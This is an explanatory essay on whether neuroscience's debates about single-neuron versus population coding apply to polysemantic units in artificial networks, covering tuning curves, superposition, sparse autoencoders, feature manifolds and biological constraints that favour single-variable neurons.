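# Do neuroscience's debates about neural coding apply to polysemantic artificial neurons?

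## What it means for a neuron to code for something

Neural coding is the study of how the activity of neurons relates to what an animal perceives, remembers and does. Neuroscientists have long been divided between the neuron doctrine, under which a single neuron can stand for one thing, such as an edge at a certain angle, and the population doctrine, under which only the joint activity of many neurons stands for anything. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, attribute a gradual shift towards the population doctrine partly to newer instruments that record many cells at once and partly to cells in the motor and associative areas of the cortex that never fitted the neuron doctrine well.

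Artificial neural networks are computer programs made of many small arithmetic parts, also called neurons, that are loosely modelled on nerve cells. A training procedure adjusts the connections between these parts until the program does its task well. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work, met their own version of the debate about neural coding when they found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page). A neuron that responds to only one thing is monosemantic. Since both fields use the word "neuron", "unit" is a useful neutral term for one neuron of an artificial network or one cell picked out of a brain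 recording.

### Firing rates, activations and tuning curves

A biological neuron communicates in spikes, brief electrical pulses that are all much alike. Researchers therefore usually reduce its activity to a firing rate, the number of spikes per second, which cannot be negative. The same cell often fires a different number of spikes each time an animal sees the same picture.

A tuning curve averages over that variation by plotting a neuron's mean firing rate against some property of the stimulus. In the classic case, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many cells in the first visual area of a cat's cortex change their firing rate with the position and orientation of an edge. The curve for orientation is bell-shaped and peaks at the cell's preferred angle. "Tuning" means any such dependence of firing rate on the stimulus.

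Saying that a neuron codes for the stimulus at the peak of its tuning curve is too simple, even when the curve is a clean bell shape. Because the curve is symmetric, an edge tilted 20 degrees to the left of the preferred angle produces the same firing rate as one tilted 20 degrees to the right, and distinguishing them requires a second neuron with a different preference. The curve is also flat at its peak, so a small change in the stimulus there hardly alters the rate. Which stimulus a neuron signals best also depends on how noisy the neuron is. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, calculated how much the responses of a typical neuron with a bell-shaped curve reveal about each stimulus. With little noise, the neuron was most informative about stimuli 37 degrees to either side of its peak, close to where the curve is steepest. When they made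 the noise four times as large, the most informative stimulus was the one at the peak.

An artificial neuron does a short calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs x₁, x₂ and so on by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

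activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A ReLU activation, like a firing rate, cannot be negative. Firing rates vary across repeated presentations of the same stimulus, whereas the same input ordinarily gives the same activation every time.

Researchers can also measure tuning curves for artificial neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, and found units in an early layer that detect curves. When the researchers rotated images that made one of these units fire, its response gradually faded while the unit tuned to the next orientation began to fire. Together, the units covered the full circle of orientations.

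### Activity as a point in space

The activities of a layer's n units at one moment are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) describes brain recordings this way. The point moves as the stimulus changes. For example, if two neurons' tuning curves for the orientation of an edge are sine waves 90 degrees out of phase, the point traces a circle as the edge turns.

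A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "text in French" or "a curve bending to the left". Each feature is usually assumed to have a direction in the same activity space, and its presence to move the activity point in that direction by an amount that grows with the feature's strength. The movements from several features are assumed to add up, so if two features have strengths f₁ and f₂ and directions w₁ and w₂, the activity is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂. A single unit carries a feature if the feature's direction runs along one axis; otherwise several units share it.

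*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) cites considerable evidence for this linear picture, though it remains a hypothesis. Some representations may not fit it. For example, language models appear to arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and researchers still dispute whether these circles are features in their own right or by-products of simpler features.

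Two units and two features are enough to show why slanted directions matter. Call the units A and B. In an aligned code, A reports the strength of feature 1 and B reports the strength of feature 2, so each unit is monosemantic. Now rotate the whole code by 45 degrees, so that

A = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and B = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

| Features present | Aligned code (A, B) | Rotated code (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
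| feature 1 only | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| feature 2 only | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| both | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

After the rotation, both units respond to both features, and someone who studied only unit B would see its activity rise equally for two unrelated things. The two units together still determine both features, with the first equal to (A + B)/√2 and the second to (B − A)/√2. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish polysemantic units from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. The example has only two features for two units, and their directions are still at right angles, so polysemantic units do not prove superposition.

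The distances between the four points are also the same in both codes. The points for feature 1 alone and feature 2 alone, for example, are 1.41 apart before and after the rotation. Kriegeskorte and Wei call the set of these distances the geometry of a representation, and they stress that differently tuned sets of neurons can produce the same geometry. But the two codes are equally readable only if noise is the same size in every direction, and the variability of a real spiking neuron tends to grow with its firing rate. Taking the square root of each response is a standard correction that roughly evens out this variability.

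Rotating the code can cause problems in an artificial network too, because a ReLU would turn the table's one negative number, −0.71, into zero. This can make two different inputs indistinguishable. Feature 2 alone at strength 2 gives the rotated code (−1.41, 1.41), which becomes (0, 1.41) after the ReLU, and both features together at strength 1 also give (0, 1.41). So where a ReLU acts on each unit separately, a network cannot rotate its code without risking a loss of information, and the axes of the single units are special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. They contrast it with word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. One can apply any reversible linear transformation to the embeddings, undo it in the next set of weights, and end up with exactly the same model, so there is no reason to expect a single axis of an embedding to mean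 anything.

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with single units but does not guarantee it. Evidence from trained networks suggests partial alignment. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on what makes the parts of an image network fire, reported that random directions in InceptionV1 often looked interpretable, but less often than the directions of single units.

### The cat-and-car unit

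That article also contains the best-known polysemantic unit, number 55 in mixed4e, a late-middle layer of InceptionV1. The method starts from an image of random noise and changes its pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. Repeating this while requiring the images to differ from each other produced cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later described the unit as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

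Olah and colleagues argue that the unit does not simply detect a visual trait that cats and cars share, such as a rounded shape with two bright spots. Their generated images show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each clearly recognizable. The procedure adds to an image only what makes the unit fire more, so a shared trait should have appeared on its own. This is good evidence, although it depends on people judging what the images show.

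A unit is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated inputs, not merely varied ones. One InceptionV1 unit responds to dog heads facing any direction, and another to many kinds of ball, but neither is polysemantic because the inputs to each have something describable in common. The distinction between varied and unrelated inputs is not sharp. Elhage and colleagues admit that they have no satisfactory definition of a feature and work with three candidates. Vaccari and colleagues raise the same worry about brains. A cell that encodes position might count as having one feature or two, depending on whether the experimenter splits position into horizontal and vertical parts, and a cell that seems to respond to one thing may not have been tested enough.

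Interpretability researchers would like to use a network's weights to learn how it works, for example by seeing that a wheel unit and a window unit feed a car unit. Polysemantic units make this difficult because, as Olah and colleagues point out, the weight between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations, and researchers can't consider them one at a time.

### Sparsity, and how a sparse autoencoder works

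If features lie along slanted directions, we need to find those directions, and the usual tool depends on sparsity. Feature sparsity means that few features are present on any given input. Most sentences, for example, are not in Korean. Activity sparsity means that few units are active at a given moment. A network can have one without the other. Bricken and colleagues tried to get monosemantic units by training language models in a way that encouraged activity sparsity, in the extreme case with a single unit active at a time. The units stayed polysemantic, because a model often predicts text better when one unit represents several features imprecisely than when it represents one exactly and ignores the rest.

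A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on activity recorded from the first. It exploits feature sparsity. Given an activity point x, it computes a strength for each entry in a long list of learned directions, z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c), and then rebuilds the activity as a weighted sum of those directions, x̂ = Dz + b. E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and each column of D is one direction. Training minimizes the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a chosen constant λ, which discourages the SAE from using many directions at once. This penalty also shrinks every strength towards zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a fixed limit. Its TopK version keeps only the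 k largest entries of z, sets the others to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. An entry in the learned list is called a latent rather than a feature because researchers have to show that it matches a feature the original network uses.

Bricken and colleagues rewrote the activity of 512 units in terms of 4,096 latents and found most of the latents far easier to describe than the units. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so even a very large set of latents misses much of the information in the model's activity.

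Researchers have applied the same method to InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) split some of its polysemantic units into cleaner parts and found curve detectors that no single unit had revealed, filling gaps in the family Olah and colleagues had described. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied layers mixed4a to mixed4e, which include the cat-and-car unit, and found that parallel branches within a layer specialise in different kinds of feature.

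Shi and colleagues collect cases in which an SAE spreads one feature over several latents, or in which two training runs on the same data give different lists of latents. They also report that, in a control experiment, SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A tidy-looking latent is therefore weaker evidence of what the network represents than it first seemed.

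### Three views on whether the older debate helps

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about cells with mixed responses, and have developed methods and theories to explain them. Views differ on how much of this work helps in interpreting polysemantic artificial neurons. One view is that brains and artificial networks face the same coding problem, so what neuroscience has learned about populations of neurons applies to both. A second is that biological constraints such as limited energy make a brain's neurons easier to interpret than a trained network's, which would limit what carries over. A third is that interpreting an artificial network is a different problem from interpreting a brain because researchers have more access to the network. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the AI company's summary of its own research, describes this access: researchers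 can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input.

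## The view that brains and artificial networks face the same coding problem

A patch of cortex and a layer of a trained network both consist of many units that together carry far more distinctions than any one unit can. In both, researchers who examine single units keep finding some that respond to several unrelated things. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), a group of neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and machine learning researchers, take this as a sign of a common problem and describe a "joint grand challenge" of explaining how distributed mechanisms produce complex behaviour.

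Neuroscientists coined the term "mixed selectivity" to describe neurons in the prefrontal cortex that are each tuned to several task variables. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) treats mixed selectivity and polysemanticity as the same phenomenon, and likens feature directions to population coding. If the comparison holds, researchers studying artificial networks can borrow methods from several decades of neuroscience and avoid its mistakes. The case is partly historical, since both fields began with single units and later moved away from them.

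### From the single cell to the population

The "neuron doctrine" was originally a claim about anatomy. Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, recounts how Santiago Ramón y Cajal argued that the brain consists of separate cells, while Camillo Golgi thought it was one continuous web. Most biologists had sided with Cajal by 1906, when the two men shared a Nobel Prize. The claim that a single neuron carries its own meaning came later and needed different evidence.

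Some of that evidence came from a 1959 study in which Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that the cells carrying signals out of a frog's retina fall into five classes, each responding to its own pattern in space and time. One class seemed to detect flies. The physiologist Horace Barlow had recorded from the same kind of cell, and in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) he admitted that he had doubted the report at first. He came to describe the cells as performing "feature extraction", which engineers were beginning to see as a necessary step in pattern recognition by machines. So the two fields already shared the word "feature" more than half a century ago.

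Hubel and Wiesel's edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex became the best-known support for the idea. According to Vaccari and colleagues, researchers then looked for the best stimulus for every neuron and assumed that any population would divide into groups of specialized neurons.

Barlow turned this outlook into five "dogmas" in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). First, researchers should study interactions between cells, rather than larger or smaller scales. Second, the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Third, experience and development both shape cells to respond to patterns that recur in the input. Fourth, perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for events about as complex as those a word stands for. Fifth, faster firing in such a neuron corresponds to greater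 certainty that its pattern is present.

Motor cortex was hard to fit into this scheme. Cells in the arm area of a monkey's motor cortex fire for a wide range of reaching directions, yet the monkey reaches accurately. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues showed how a population of such cells could specify a direction precisely. Suppose that each cell's rate for a movement in direction θ is b + m·cos(θ − θᵢ), where θᵢ is the cell's preferred direction, b its baseline rate and m the depth of its tuning. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, scaled by how far its rate lies above or below baseline. In two dimensions, if the preferred directions of n cells cover the circle evenly, the arrows add up to one of length nm/2 that points exactly along θ. With real cells and movements in three dimensions, the researchers found that the summed arrow, which they called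 the population vector, pointed close to the direction of the actual movement.

The population vector still gives each cell a meaning, which is its preferred direction. Later findings undermined that too. Vaccari and colleagues recall that motor neurons were found to be tuned both to high-level properties of a movement, such as its trajectory and speed, and to low-level ones, such as muscle force. The correlations between a cell's activity and the movement also changed over time, so a given motor neuron had no stable meaning. Many researchers stopped looking for one and instead began to treat motor cortex as a dynamical system, whose joint activity drives behaviour as it moves through a space of possible states.

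New recording instruments made it practical to analyse many neurons jointly. Saxena and Cunningham (2019), in *Towards the neural population doctrine*, reviewed what joint analysis had added in four areas, including artificial neural networks, and saw a trend towards treating populations as the essential unit of computation. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience*, extended the programme from movement to cognition, though they described the population doctrine only as "drawing level" with the single-neuron doctrine. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of methods for analysing population activity, centres on the population state, which is the recorded neurons' joint position in activity space. Responses that look disorderly in individual neurons can form an orderly path through this space when the neurons are analysed together.

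### The course of interpretability

Interpretability researchers also began with single units, and Black and colleagues cite the neuron doctrine's record in neuroscience as a reason to start there. Until about 2020, much of the work consisted of finding units that detect curves, faces or wheels, and tracing how they connect. Black and colleagues found that a single unit in a language model can also respond to unrelated inputs. One unit in GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "lame", and to some prepositions.

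The order of events was less tidy than the parallel suggests, because doubts about single units came before most of the work on them. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the history of the idea, Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed what might cause polysemantic units as early as the 1980s. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that single units in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random directions. The field turned to feature directions in earnest only after 2022, when Elhage and colleagues proposed a theory of superposition and, soon after, researchers could use SAEs to search for directions automatically.

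By 2026 researchers had found problems with single directions too. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, starts from the finding that some concepts occupy curved surfaces, or manifolds, in activity space. The researchers trained SAEs on artificial data containing doughnuts, spheres and Möbius strips, and varied how many directions an SAE could use at once. In some cases the SAE "shattered" a surface, giving each spot on it a separate latent. In others a few shared latents acted as coordinates for the whole surface. In the intermediate case, which the researchers call dilution, each latent covers a region and neighbouring regions overlap.

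Real networks showed dilution. On a surface for temperature, one latent fired for cold weather and another for extreme heat, and looking at either one alone would not show that the two belonged to one scale. To address this, Goodfire grouped latents by their firing patterns and examined each group together, which uncovered many such surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model from Meta. This shows that such surfaces exist but not how common they are, which Shi and colleagues consider an open question.

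### Neural manifolds and feature manifolds

Neuroscientists had been studying manifolds for years by then, which strengthens the case for a shared problem. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) describes manifolds in biological and artificial networks together. These manifolds arise whenever the activity of a set of units varies, whether in response to stimuli or through internal dynamics.

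Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, separates three ways of counting a manifold's dimensions. A paper crane, for example, is a two-dimensional sheet folded into a three-dimensional shape. For a brain recording, the ambient dimension is the number of recorded neurons, the embedding dimension is the number of straight axes needed to contain the activity, and the intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the manifold itself. In rats, researchers recorded more than a hundred grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places. The activity lay mostly within six dimensions and formed a torus there, the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut.

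The same distinctions apply to a language model. A concept with one intrinsic dimension, such as temperature, can be represented as a curve that spans several embedding dimensions. Because an SAE represents features as straight lines, it will need several latents to cover the curve.

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers usually use the word "manifold" for different things. A neural manifold is the surface on which the activity of the whole recorded population lies during a task, whereas a feature manifold holds the values of one property. Text about a cold morning in Paris would put a language model at one point on its temperature surface and also at points on its surfaces for place and time of day. The model's activity would be roughly the sum of those points.

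Laboratory tasks may hide this difference. Perich points out that low-dimensional activity is probably to be expected in the narrow tasks where neuroscientists first found it. When a rat wanders around a box, its position is the main thing that changes, so the manifold of its grid cells' activity is also the manifold for that one property. When many properties vary at once, the manifold of the whole population's activity should differ from the manifold for any one property. Recent recordings from mice fit this, since capturing the animals' responses to stimuli took nearly as many dimensions as there were neurons. Methods for unfolding a single manifold therefore do not carry over directly to a language model, where researchers first have to separate one manifold from the others, as Goodfire did by grouping latents.

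### Recovering features in three steps

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) try to turn the parallel into a theory in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*), with details in a 2025 preprint, *From superposition to sparse codes*. In the theory, the world contains N features with strengths z, most of them zero at any moment. An unknown process g turns them into data, such as an image, and a network f turns the data into the activity y of its M units. Both g and f are highly nonlinear, and the theory concerns the combined mapping from z to y.

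A network might represent a combination of objects by simply adding its activity for each one. The researchers had GPT-4 make pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together, and passed them through an image network. The activity for the elephant plus the activity for the ball came close to the activity for the joint picture. Across ten such examples, the match was far better than a baseline, but adding up the pixels of the pictures gave no such match. Ten examples in one network are too few to show that this holds generally.

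The theory starts from identifiability, the study of when data determine the hidden causes behind them. Klindt and colleagues use a 2024 theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, which assumes that examples of each class cluster together in the space of hidden features and that training reaches the best possible classifier. Under these assumptions, the network's activity y is a linear function of the features z, written y = Φz, where each column of the table Φ is the direction of one feature. The network has in effect undone the complicated process that produced the image, except for a linear mixing.

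Sparse coding then recovers the features from the mixed activity. With more features than units, y = Φz has many solutions, but usually only one with few nonzero entries. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals, guarantees recovery with high probability if at most K of the N features are present and the number of units, M, exceeds a constant times K·log(N/K). For a million possible features with 100 present at a time, K·log(N/K) is about 920, so far fewer than a million units are needed.

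Since Φ is unknown, a sparse coding method has to learn the directions and the strengths together, usually by holding one fixed while adjusting the other. An SAE saves time by computing the strengths in a single pass. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that this shortcut cannot reach the best possible recovery, which may help explain why SAEs trained on different networks do not always find the same latents.

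Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so the researchers measure how interpretable the results are. They assume that a true feature is easier to understand than a mixture, as a detector for elephants is easier to understand than one for elephants and balls. They score each unit or latent separately between 0 and 1, then average the scores. Relabelling the units doesn't change the average, but mixing features lowers it, so a higher average suggests a code closer to the true features.

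One way to get scores is the word intrusion task, in which people look for the odd word out in a list such as "one, two, three, elephant". In a 2012 study that Klindt and colleagues cite, precision on this kind of task was 46% for ordinary word vectors and 92% for sparse ones. The task can itself be ambiguous. In "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" if the subject is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems.

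### The assumption about the number of units

The theorem behind the first step assumes as many units as features (M = N). In superposition there are fewer units than features (M < N), which is the main reason sparse coding is needed. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee linearity in the case that the rest of the theory is about. Klindt and colleagues list this mismatch among the open questions in their preprint.

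Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, offer a partial reply. They replace the number of features with the "effective dimension", the number of independent combinations of features on which the correct labels depend. They prove that if the labels depend on only 50 weighted sums of 1,000 features, a network with at least 50 units will represent those sums linearly at its optimum. If few features are present at a time, and no two sparse sets of features give the same 50 sums, a sparse method can in principle recover all 1,000 features from the 50 units. The number of units, M, can therefore be much smaller than the number of features, N.

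They also tested the threshold in simulations with an effective dimension of eight. With fewer than eight units, a nonlinear network fitted the labels better than a linear one. With eight or more, both fitted almost perfectly. In a separate test of recovery, a method that had to learn the directions itself matched the true features with a correlation of about 0.86 when only one feature was present at a time, and did much worse as more were present.

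The reply covers the kind of superposition in Zhou and Klindt's setting, where directions overlap because the labels depend on blends of features. Elhage and colleagues considered a different case, where each feature matters separately and the network has too few units to keep them all apart. The effective dimension then exceeds the number of units, and the guarantee no longer holds. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best network in this case is generally nonlinear, but their proof assumes that the feature values fill out a region of space, which strictly sparse features do not. Neither result settles what happens when features are sparse, all of them matter, and units are scarce.

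It is also hard to tell which side of the threshold a real model is on. Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 numbers to represent each word or word fragment and chooses the next one from about 128,000 candidates, so the effective dimension of its task could be well above 4,096. And the theorem concerns the activity that feeds the final readout, but researchers often train SAEs on middle layers.

The evidence from brains is even weaker. In 2023 Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues searched for directions that were easier to interpret than single units, and found them both in artificial networks and in recordings of brain responses to images. They took this as a sign that the brain may use superposition too. But a rotated code without superposition, like the earlier two-unit example, would give the same result.

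Zhou and Klindt also tested whether a unit with a clear meaning in one system has a close match in another, as it should if both systems have recovered the same features. This pattern held for all twelve pairings of four image networks, and more weakly for language models. Between two macaques, with 58 and 110 neurons from a late visual area, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. That comparison was also between two monkeys, so it does not show that brains and artificial networks share features.

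### A neuron doctrine for directions

A deeper difficulty with the parallel is that the population doctrine takes the joint state of many neurons as its unit, whereas research on feature directions still looks for one carrier per meaning. He et al. list the claim that features are the fundamental unit of analysis among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks through their internal parts. This approach resembles the older neuron doctrine set out in Barlow's dogmas. Barlow wanted as complete a representation as possible with as few active neurons as possible, and an SAE's training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. Barlow's high-level neurons stood for things about as complex as a word, and researchers label latents with words or short phrases. Barlow read a high firing rate as certainty, and Goodfire describes an early hope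 that a latent's strength would express something like intensity or confidence.

The scoring method of Klindt and colleagues builds in the same preference. It rates units one at a time, so a code that makes sense only when many units are read together scores low, however much information it carries. A population theorist could object that rotating a code preserves its geometry, so the score measures convenience for human readers. The 2012 study of word vectors gives this objection some support, because its sparse vectors were about twice as easy for people to interpret as the ordinary ones but predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well.

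But population neuroscientists also look for meaningful directions. Ebitz and Hayden's core concepts include coding dimensions, which are directions in the space of population states that track something such as the value of a choice. Neuroscientists differ from SAE researchers mainly in the scope of their search. They typically look for a few axes that match variables they put into the experiment, then study how the state moves relative to them. SAE researchers want the full list of features, including ones nobody thought to look for.

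The neuron doctrine combines two claims. The first is that a single cell carries a meaning, and the second is that meanings are separate items, each with its own carrier. Interpretability researchers have largely given up the first claim but kept the second. With feature manifolds, the carrier is a surface instead of a line, but each surface still belongs to one concept. Representation engineering, a method of finding and editing concepts in a model's activity, also works on one concept at a time, even though He and colleagues trace it to the population view.

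Two results challenge the idea of separate items. Klindt and colleagues raise the binding problem. If a scene's activity is just the sum of its features, then "a blue triangle and a red square" gives the same total as "a blue square and a red triangle", so a network that distinguishes the scenes must represent something about how the features combine. Black and colleagues scaled up the activity that a picture of a cougar produced in one layer of an image network. The activity's direction stayed the same, but the network began to classify the picture as a cheetah, because the larger values switched units in later layers on or off.

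Black and colleagues responded by using a different unit of analysis, the polytope, which is a region of activity space within which the same later units stay on and the network behaves linearly. A polytope depends on the joint state of many units, so this approach is closer to a population doctrine than most work on feature directions. But the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of units, and they accept that polytopes are far harder to reason about than directions.

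Neuroscience's arguments against treating the single cell as the carrier of information therefore apply fairly directly to artificial units, while its work on how a population's joint state changes over time has had less influence on SAE research. Fitch disputes even the first part of that transfer, arguing that each biological neuron computes a complex nonlinear function of its inputs, roughly equal in capacity to an entire artificial network of the 1990s. If he is right, a cell computes much more than an artificial unit does, and a reason to look beyond single units is not necessarily a reason to look beyond single cells. Coding may also differ between brain areas. Klindt and colleagues note that population codes are prevalent in motor control but seem less frequent in visual areas, and they leave the reason to future work.

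## The view that biological constraints make brain neurons easier to read

Some brain cells fit the neuron doctrine well. In a rat's entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, grid cells track where the animal is, while separate object-vector cells fire when it is at a particular distance and direction from an object. The same population could carry the same information if every cell responded to a mix of position and objects, because rotating a code preserves its information. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that brains often avoid such mixtures because firing rates cannot be negative and firing uses energy. Under these constraints, the code that uses the least energy is often one in which each neuron tracks a single variable.

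An artificial network trained without the same constraints is less likely to develop such a code, so its units should be harder to interpret than a brain's neurons. Whittington and Dorrell suspect that few other biological details matter much here, and would guess that ion channels, dendrites and glia (the brain's supporting cells) are among those that usually matter less.

### Three symmetries and what breaks them

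The argument depends on symmetries, which are changes to the neurons that leave a network's output the same. For example, one can halve every neuron's activity and double the weights that read it out, rotate the code and undo the rotation in the next set of weights, or swap two neurons along with all their connections. As long as nothing penalizes such changes, the task alone does not determine what an individual neuron does.

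Energy limits fix the scale of a network's activity. Suppose a network has a penalty of A on its squared activity and W on its squared weights. Multiplying the activity by c and dividing the read-out weights by c changes the total penalty to c²A + W/c², which is lowest at a single scale. A penalty on squared activity does not favor one rotation over another, however, because a rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged.

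Non-negativity does rule out rotations, since rotating a code usually pushes some neuron's activity below zero. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) worked out a condition under which it rules out all of them, so that all equally efficient populations contain the same neurons in a different order. Roughly, the neurons' tuning curves have to be different enough. For example, if two neurons each respond to one place along a track, and each is silent where the other fires, any rotation makes one of them negative somewhere. If the two places overlap heavily, some rotations keep both neurons non-negative, and the tuning of single neurons becomes partly arbitrary.

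Neurons can't be swapped freely when they differ from each other or when their position matters. Long connections use space and energy, so placing similarly tuned neurons close together is efficient, and genes fix some neurons' types, such as excitatory or inhibitory. Artificial networks trained with a penalty on wiring develop maps like those on the surface of the visual cortex. Limits on swapping affect where a neuron sits rather than whether it follows one variable, so the case for readable neurons depends mainly on constraints on rotation.

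If the constraints determine the tuning of single neurons, that tuning is evidence about how the brain solves a problem. Whittington and Dorrell compare grid cells with place cells, hippocampal neurons that typically fire in one part of an environment. The two populations' activity looks very similar when each is projected onto a few dimensions, but the single cells are clearly different, and this difference led researchers to develop separate models of what each population is for. Whittington and Dorrell concede that the comparison is slightly unfair to the population doctrine, because other population analyses would distinguish the two.

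### The price of an offset

A small calculation shows why non-negative firing rates and the need to save energy together favour neurons that each encode a single variable. Let a and b be independent variables, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. A firing rate can't be negative, so a neuron encoding a needs an offset of 1, which makes its rate a + 1. Its energy use, measured as mean squared activity, is the variance of a, which is 1/3, plus the square of the offset, which is 1. The total for two such neurons, one for a and one for b, is about 2.67.

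If the variables are instead mixed at 45 degrees, one neuron carries (a + b)/√2 and the other carries (a − b)/√2. Each still has a variance of 1/3. But the first falls to −1.41 when a and b are both −1, and the second falls equally far when a is −1 and b is 1. Both neurons therefore need an offset of 1.41 to stay non-negative. The square of that offset is 2, so the total rises to 4.67. The larger offset raises the mixed neurons' activity all the time, although they need it only at rare extremes.

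The result reverses if a and b never reach their extremes together. Suppose they are spread evenly over the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 1. They are still uncorrelated and each still reaches −1, but when one is near an extreme, the other is near zero. The mixed neurons now need an offset of only 0.71.

| Joint range of a and b | Code | Variance per neuron | Offset per neuron | Total mean squared activity |
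|---|---|---|---|---|
| square | aligned | 0.33 | 1 | 2.67 |
| square | mixed | 0.33 | 1.41 | 4.67 |
| diamond | aligned | 0.17 | 1 | 2.33 |
| diamond | mixed | 0.17 | 0.71 | 1.33 |

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, turned this into an exact condition. They considered a linear code that must reproduce its variables perfectly while minimizing squared activity and squared weights. They computed an ellipse from the variables' minimum values and correlations, and proved that each neuron follows at most one variable if and only if the ellipse fits inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every data point. In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not inside the diamond. Variables therefore don't need to be statistically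 independent to get separate neurons, and can even be strongly correlated, provided that all the extreme combinations occur.

Whether the condition holds can depend on a single data point: in one of Dorrell and colleagues' datasets, removing one point switched the best code from single-variable neurons to mixed ones. This sensitivity comes from requiring perfect reconstruction. When they let the network give up some accuracy to save energy, it ignored very improbable points.

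### Simulations, and a correction

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) introduced the theory in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* and tested it in trained networks. They drew six independent, evenly distributed variables, scrambled them with a random rotation, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 188 linear units to produce a different mixture of the six. The network was never given the unmixed variables. The researchers added penalties for negative activity, squared activity and squared weights, then measured how much information each hidden unit carried about each variable. With all three penalties, the units divided into groups that each followed one variable. Dropping any one penalty produced units that mixed variables. The weight penalty matters because without it the network could shrink its activity almost to nothing and compensate with very large weights.

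Deeper networks mostly behaved similarly. In a network with five hidden layers of ReLU units, every layer learned single-variable units. But when the researchers cubed the inputs, the network first had to undo this nonlinear distortion, and only the later layers separated the variables. Autoencoders, which are trained to reproduce their own input, also recovered the variables. One trained on images of simple 3D scenes with six varying properties scored as well as methods designed for this purpose, and often better.

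A ReLU both prevents negative activity and silences many units, so either effect could have been responsible. To find out which, Whittington and colleagues tried activity sparsity penalties of several strengths, and the units stayed mixed. This happened because a sparsity penalty penalizes the sum of absolute activities, and for evenly spread variables this sum is slightly smaller when the code is rotated so that each neuron mixes them. If a and b from the example could go negative, the mean absolute activity per neuron would be 0.50 in the aligned code and 0.47 in the mixed one.

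That result depends on the variables being dense, meaning that all of them vary all the time. In another simulation, only one of six categories was present at a time, and both the sparsity penalty and the biological constraints produced single-category units. Most features in language models are sparse, so they resemble the categories more than the dense variables. For such features, non-negativity may not be the only way to get readable units.

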